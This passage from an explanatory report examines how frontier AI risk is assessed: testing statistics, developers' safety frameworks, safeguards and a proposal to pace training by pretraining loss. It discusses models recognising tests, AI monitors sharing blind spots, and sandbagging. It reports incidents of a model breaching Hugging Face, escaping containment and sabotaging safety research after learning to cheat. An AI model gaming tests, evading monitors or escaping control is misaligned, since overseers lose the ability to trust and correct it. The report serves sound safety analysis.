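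$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Tests with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |

Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To support that figure by testing alone, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Manufacturers instead calculate the risk from the system's design and the measured failure rates of its parts. Nobody knows how to break a language model's behaviour down into parts that would allow the same calculation.

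If testers see one failure in $n$ cases, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. Developers will usually retrain the model to remove the fault, but this produces a different model, so strictly they should restart the count from zero. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a model passes by luck. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 fresh cases without a failure. If developers retrain it ten times without lowering that rate, and test each new version on 1,000 fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

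The rule's assumptions are a bigger problem than its arithmetic. Real users may send requests unlike those in the test, and attackers deliberately look for such requests. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 99% of test cases and always behaves well in those. Only 100 of 10,000 clean results then show how it behaves when it sees no sign of a test, so its highest plausible failure rate in that situation is 3% rather than 0.03%. Anthropic lists this problem among the limitations of its Risk Report, saying that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

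OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), which also discusses awareness of testing, describes combining fixed tests with simulated deployment, monitoring during training and real use, and audits in which testers try to expose misbehaviour. Simulated deployment should bring the test cases closer to real use, and audits can find failures that random sampling would miss. But an audit that finds no failures has no equivalent of the $3/n$ rule, because the auditors did not choose their cases at random.

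Another weakness of ability tests is that models outgrow them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of one of its entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of most of the tests of autonomous work, so they could no longer show how far it was from that threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and they had all agreed, about one in six of their colleagues could still have disagreed.

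### What do developers and regulators now require?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework for managing severe risks, which calls for stronger protections when models reach certain levels of capability. The frameworks deal mostly with existing models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, calls for a strong argument that the risk is low. It does not require a forecast of a model's abilities before training. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough, so the policy relies on this argument and no longer lists fixed controls for each future level.

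Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed for what developers could not predict by setting a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra compute. The buffer was meant to ensure that tests gave a warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic removed it in 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large it should be.

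GPT-3's addition scores show how hard it is to choose the size of a compute buffer. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 8% and the largest model scored 80%. Both trained on the same number of tokens, so the largest used about 13 times as much compute. A sixfold buffer above the smaller model would have ended between the two, where OpenAI had no model, so nobody can say whether it would have been enough, even for this one harmless skill.

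Anthropic also ties the timing of its assessments less closely to training than it once did. In 2024 the company called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

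The policy does apply to some models before release. A Risk Report has to cover internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. These include, at a minimum, any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic decides that it has such a model after one report and before the next, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that decision, so the model may already be in use inside the company. In its August report, Anthropic also describes a review before internal deployment.

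Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with High capability in a dangerous area needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI found that the second rule is hard to apply on time. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how just a few days of evaluations led the company to decide that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in a coming model, Astra. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed that the model has this capability. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction.

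So OpenAI was already well into developing Astra when its tests showed that the model needed safeguards during development. To have those safeguards ready from the start, a developer has to either forecast whether a run will reach the Critical level or treat every large run as if it might. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then began revising the framework.

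Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last updated in April, also sets capability levels. The company says it uses protocols to detect when models reach these levels at any point in their life cycle, which would include training. A newsletter article, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

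The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a forecast. Signatories agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and to justify the estimate. They also agree to run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they can define by training compute, and to leave a safety margin for errors such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability. But this forecast only covers timing, so a company could get the date right without knowing what a particular training run will produce.

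OpenAI explains how it meets the Code and a similar Californian law in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Legal compute thresholds determine which models it covers, whereas the Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds.

Many companies have made similar promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares policies from 2025, lists several shared elements, including an intention to bring out a model's full abilities in tests, a timetable for evaluations, and conditions for halting development. An intention to test for full ability is weaker than a numerical margin, because testers can't know how much ability they have missed.

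### Can anyone assure a system that nobody designed?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that present methods cannot make a very capable AI safe. In their view, developers grow these systems instead of designing them. Developers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights, but not what the finished weights do. Training selects for good behaviour, but many different internal goals could produce that behaviour during training and different behaviour in new conditions.

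Their most important point is that developers can safely test only an AI that is too weak to escape correction, but the results have to hold for one that is strong enough to escape it. If the results don't carry over, developers can't try again. More tests on the weaker system would not fix this, because the $3/n$ rule assumes that the test cases come from the same mix as real use, and no safe test includes a real chance for the AI to take control.

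One reply is that developers don't need to know a model's goals if they can show what it is unable to do. A model that can't plan sabotage and keep it hidden can't carry it out, whatever its goals are. Anthropic begins its August argument this way, claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. For weaker models, inability is good evidence of safety and requires no theory of how training shapes goals, but this evidence becomes weaker as models improve. In its own policy, Anthropic expects to rely mainly on arguments from inability at first, and later to need support from monitoring, restricted access and evidence about a model's tendencies.

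In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be made safe.

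Looking inside models would answer Yudkowsky and Soares most directly, because it could give developers something closer to design analysis. Naidu and colleagues read the carry digits of a sum from inside a small transformer, and erasing those digits damaged its arithmetic as expected. But they knew what to look for, and finding an unknown goal in a frontier model is much harder. Until developers can do that reliably, this reply depends partly on methods that don't exist yet.

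### Does gradual scaling give enough warning?

Amodei's view fits a strategy that needs only short-range forecasts. If each model is slightly more capable than the last, developers can learn most of what they need to know about the next one by testing the current one, and they can correct mistakes while the harm is still small. GPT-3's addition scores, which Ganguli and colleagues used to illustrate surprise, also support this strategy. The score rose from under 1% at 6 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion, but a developer who tested the 13-billion-parameter model in between would have seen 8% and known that the ability was emerging.

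Only a developer who was testing addition would have seen that warning. A small increase in compute can also come with a large increase in ability, because better post-training or a new way of prompting can raise a score without further pretraining. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

People also have to agree that a warning has occurred, which has proved difficult. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. To recognise a doubling, the company has to estimate how fast progress would have been without much help from AI, which is itself a kind of forecast. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, and admits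 that it is hard to apply.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, the company rated the risk from automated research as low but was less sure of this than before, because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published this conclusion on 5 November, nearly four months later. Such a delay does little harm if progress is slow and the threshold is well below the danger, but with faster progress, several new models could arrive before anyone settles the question.

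Finally, a warning helps only if the developer acts on it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research group GovAI, notes that Anthropic at first committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The current policy firmly commits Anthropic to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its competitors have strong protections. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. That may be true, but it means that gradual scaling protects the public only as well as competition allows. Developers could also agree to measure their scaling steps by something they can forecast well, such as pretraining loss.

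### Can safeguards replace prediction?

A third approach tries to rely less on prediction. If a model is confined to a secure environment, a monitor watches what it does, and software blocks dangerous actions, the developer may not need to know in advance what the model will attempt. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes such safeguards for each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. This approach suits the evidence on training because it can deal with an ability that appears suddenly or a behaviour that depends on the random seed, provided the model cannot defeat the safeguards.

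Safeguards can also improve with experience in a way that forecasts of an untrained model can't. In July 2026, an OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* then announced tighter security for research environments and wider monitoring of models' written reasoning. The breach happened before release, so a check made only at release would have come too late.

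But developers also have to show that safeguards work. A monitor that catches all of 1,000 simulated attacks could still miss 0.3% of similar ones and might miss a larger share of unfamiliar ones. Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the blog post on Anthropic's report, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its protective classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after one of them reached an outside chatbot from a restricted environment and the automatic shutdown failed.

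Adding layers of protection helps less if they share a weakness. Suppose an isolated environment and a monitor each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, only 1% get past both. But if 5% of dangerous actions exploit a flaw they share, about 5.3% get past both, and a third layer with the same flaw lowers this only to about 5.0%. Shared flaws are a real possibility when AI models do the monitoring, because a monitor may have the same blind spots as a model from the same family. Anthropic plans to use AI to search the records of its development work for problems, and warns in its policy that highly capable models might manipulate the evidence in a risk assessment.

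It also matters whether a safeguard acts before or after the damage. In its August report, Anthropic separates blocking measures, which can stop an action, from monitoring that reviews records later, and it assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. Later review may be enough if a model deletes a file that has a backup, but it is no use once a model has copied itself somewhere else.

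Developers who rely on safeguards therefore still need a rough forecast, because they have to build protections for a model before they can measure how capable it is. The forecast can be much cruder than a predicted benchmark score. A developer could assume that the next model will be one capability level higher than expected and prepare for that. This margin takes substantial resources, since OpenAI's new monitoring alone takes about 20% extra compute according to Constantin, but developers don't have to predict which abilities the model will have.

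## Could limits on pretraining loss be used to pace development?

Gradual scaling works only if competing companies agree on how to measure the size of a step. Pretraining loss is an obvious measure because developers can forecast it before a run begins. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which argued for using pretraining loss to compare companies and inform shared safety standards. Anthropic replied twelve days later with its own data and several objections.

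### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki treats a language model as a compressor. If a model gives the next token a probability $p$, a computer can store that token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a model with a lower loss compresses text into a smaller file. In his view, most other techniques in AI only make use of the intelligence that comes from training a better compressor.

OpenAI therefore published the log-perplexity of its base models (models before post-training) from GPT-3.5 onward. It measured each model on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

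Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. A log-perplexity of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, while GPT-4's perplexity was about 2.5. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that developers may not be testing for them yet. He also expects alignment audits to become less reliable and models to recognise tests more often.

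He proposes that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He leaves the value of the first limit to a future industry standard.

### Why did the trend break in 2026?

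In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures by release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, reports a speed-up of between 4 and 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend.

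Any forecast depends heavily on which line is used. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one.

The old rate also averages over very uneven progress. Pretraining loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as the fitted line falls over the whole period up to the break. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, although GPT-4.5 did better.

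One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and spare compute at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had similarly described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If this is right, some of the acceleration should fade once OpenAI works through the backlog. But according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Pachocki thinks a similar burst of advances could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

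The measurement could also be wrong. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and notes that OpenAI has only a small amount of held-out data. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer, each was harder to predict, so unadjusted figures would understate progress before 2026 and exaggerate the break.

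Anthropic's loss curve comes from different data. Techkoll reports that it also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits the catching-up explanation fairly well and suggests that not all of the acceleration was specific to OpenAI or its test set.

A break like this is consistent with scaling laws. A scaling law holds only for a fixed training recipe, while a trend over time also depends on how fast recipes improve, how much compute a company can get, and when it decides to train. Even if OpenAI had accurately forecast each of these losses before the run, the graph by date would still have a break. Outsiders can't separate the causes, which is presumably why Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wants to see the same losses plotted against training compute.

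Progress probably doesn't come from more compute alone. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, and many took far less. This is an argument for limiting loss rather than compute, since a compute limit doesn't account for better training recipes.

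### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and says he is eager to work on shared measures, but he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The most important is that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

As evidence, he compares loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the group behind the original index, explains that the index combines many benchmarks into one score per model using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so it can place models on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic added hundreds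 of benchmarks, most of them private, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

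Loss seems to be informative about models with similar post-training, but a poor guide when post-training differs. In the table, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the long reinforcement learning on reasoning that produced o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher.

That may also explain an odd feature of the 2026 data. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, as a reasoning model does when it works through a problem before answering. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays nearly flat. So OpenAI's models could have improved steadily on the indices, first mostly through better reasoning and later through better pretraining. If this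 hypothesis is right, a limit on loss would have restrained OpenAI very little in 2024 and 2025, when its models were improving quickly.

### Gaming and side effects

Developers normally want the lowest loss possible. A limit on how low it could go would give them a reason to make it look higher, which is easy. Suppose one token in 1,000 in the test text is a rare symbol, and a company trains its model to give that symbol a probability of $e^{-100}$. Each occurrence then has a loss of 100, which adds 0.1 to the average. A model with a true loss of 0.65 would have a measured loss of 0.75 and be about as capable as before.

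In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity. An auditor would notice that at once. Catching subtler tricks would require someone who could read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to recover abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would be hard to classify. For example, a company might have a good technical reason to train its models to predict several tokens at once, and doing so might make their loss worse.

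Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), another Chinese news report, reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The worry is more credible because, in an earlier Anthropic experiment, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research. We can only guess how far companies would shift their effort, since they already have strong reasons to do as much reinforcement learning as they can.

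Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone is enough to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build even more capable systems despite the limit. They also worry about overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused. If companies keep finding better pretraining methods but the limit stops them from using those methods at full scale, the loss could drop very fast once someone lifts or breaks the limit. Someone could also steal the methods in the meantime.

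Despite all this, they support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect that it would gain some time and that companies could improve the standard later, but they think other ways of pacing would be better. They would like it much more if it also restricted research on new pretraining methods.

### Comparing loss across tokenisers

Per-token losses from different companies aren't comparable. Davidmanheim says Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. These shorter tokens would make Anthropic's models look closer to any shared limit than they are.

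If both companies use the same text, the correction, much like Magic's, is to divide the loss per token by the average number of characters per token. Suppose company A has a loss of 0.75 per token with 4 characters per token, and company B has 0.60 with 3 characters per token. A's loss per character is 0.1875 and B's is 0.200, so B's model looks 20% better per token but is about 7% worse per character. A shared limit of 0.69 per token would stop A at 0.1725 per character and B at 0.23, long before B's model was as good as A's.

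Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that such adjustments aren't hard and that the company hadn't made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim accepts that the wording allows for adjustments, but thinks a good-faith proposal shouldn't leave it to competitors to explain why they need them.

The conversion can't fix differences in the text itself. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the two published curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set. It would have to cover more than code. Magnusson and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, the collection of test texts that Marin uses, to measure loss separately in 546 domains, because a model's loss on one kind of text may not predict its loss on another. Someone would then have to decide how much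 weight to give each domain.

### Pacing by delay

A company can also slow down without agreeing on any measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

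A delay avoids the tokeniser problem, and a company can start one on its own. But it ends on a set date rather than when monitoring has improved, and six weeks is short. At OpenAI's recent rate, log-perplexity falls by about 0.018 in that time. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so better methods can accumulate, as they can under a limit on loss.

### Which problems could a better measure solve?

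Measuring loss per character on shared text would remove the tokeniser objection and most of the difficulty of comparing companies. Kaplan wants to go further and track overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit that counted ability after training would include the gains from reinforcement learning, so companies would have much less incentive to shift effort there.

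Loss should still be part of the measure, because a company can forecast it and check it against a limit before paying for the training run. Marin's forecasts for fixed recipes were within 1%. At a log-perplexity of 0.70, that is 0.007, or about two weeks of progress at OpenAI's recent rate. Ability after training is much harder to forecast, so a company might not learn that it had crossed that part of the limit until the model existed.

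Extra measures would make gaming harder but would not end it, since a company could also make a model underperform on ability tests. Dealing with that calls for auditors with access to the code, the data and the model. Only restrictions on research, or on the compute available for it, would directly address overhang, because overhang isn't a measurement problem.

A better measure also wouldn't settle where to put the limit. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The lowest loss that any model could reach, the floor, is also unknown, and it affects how much compute is needed to reach the next limit. With a fixed recipe and an exponent of 0.18, borrowed from the corrected Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about 2.5 times the compute if the floor is 0.3 and about 25 times if it is 0.6.

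Larsen and colleagues aren't much troubled by this, because they think developers should slow down now whatever the exact threshold is. Deciding when to resume is harder. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or is likely to find out soon. Any method that replaced monitoring written reasoning would itself have to be tested, and companies that wanted to resume would have an incentive to prefer an easy test.
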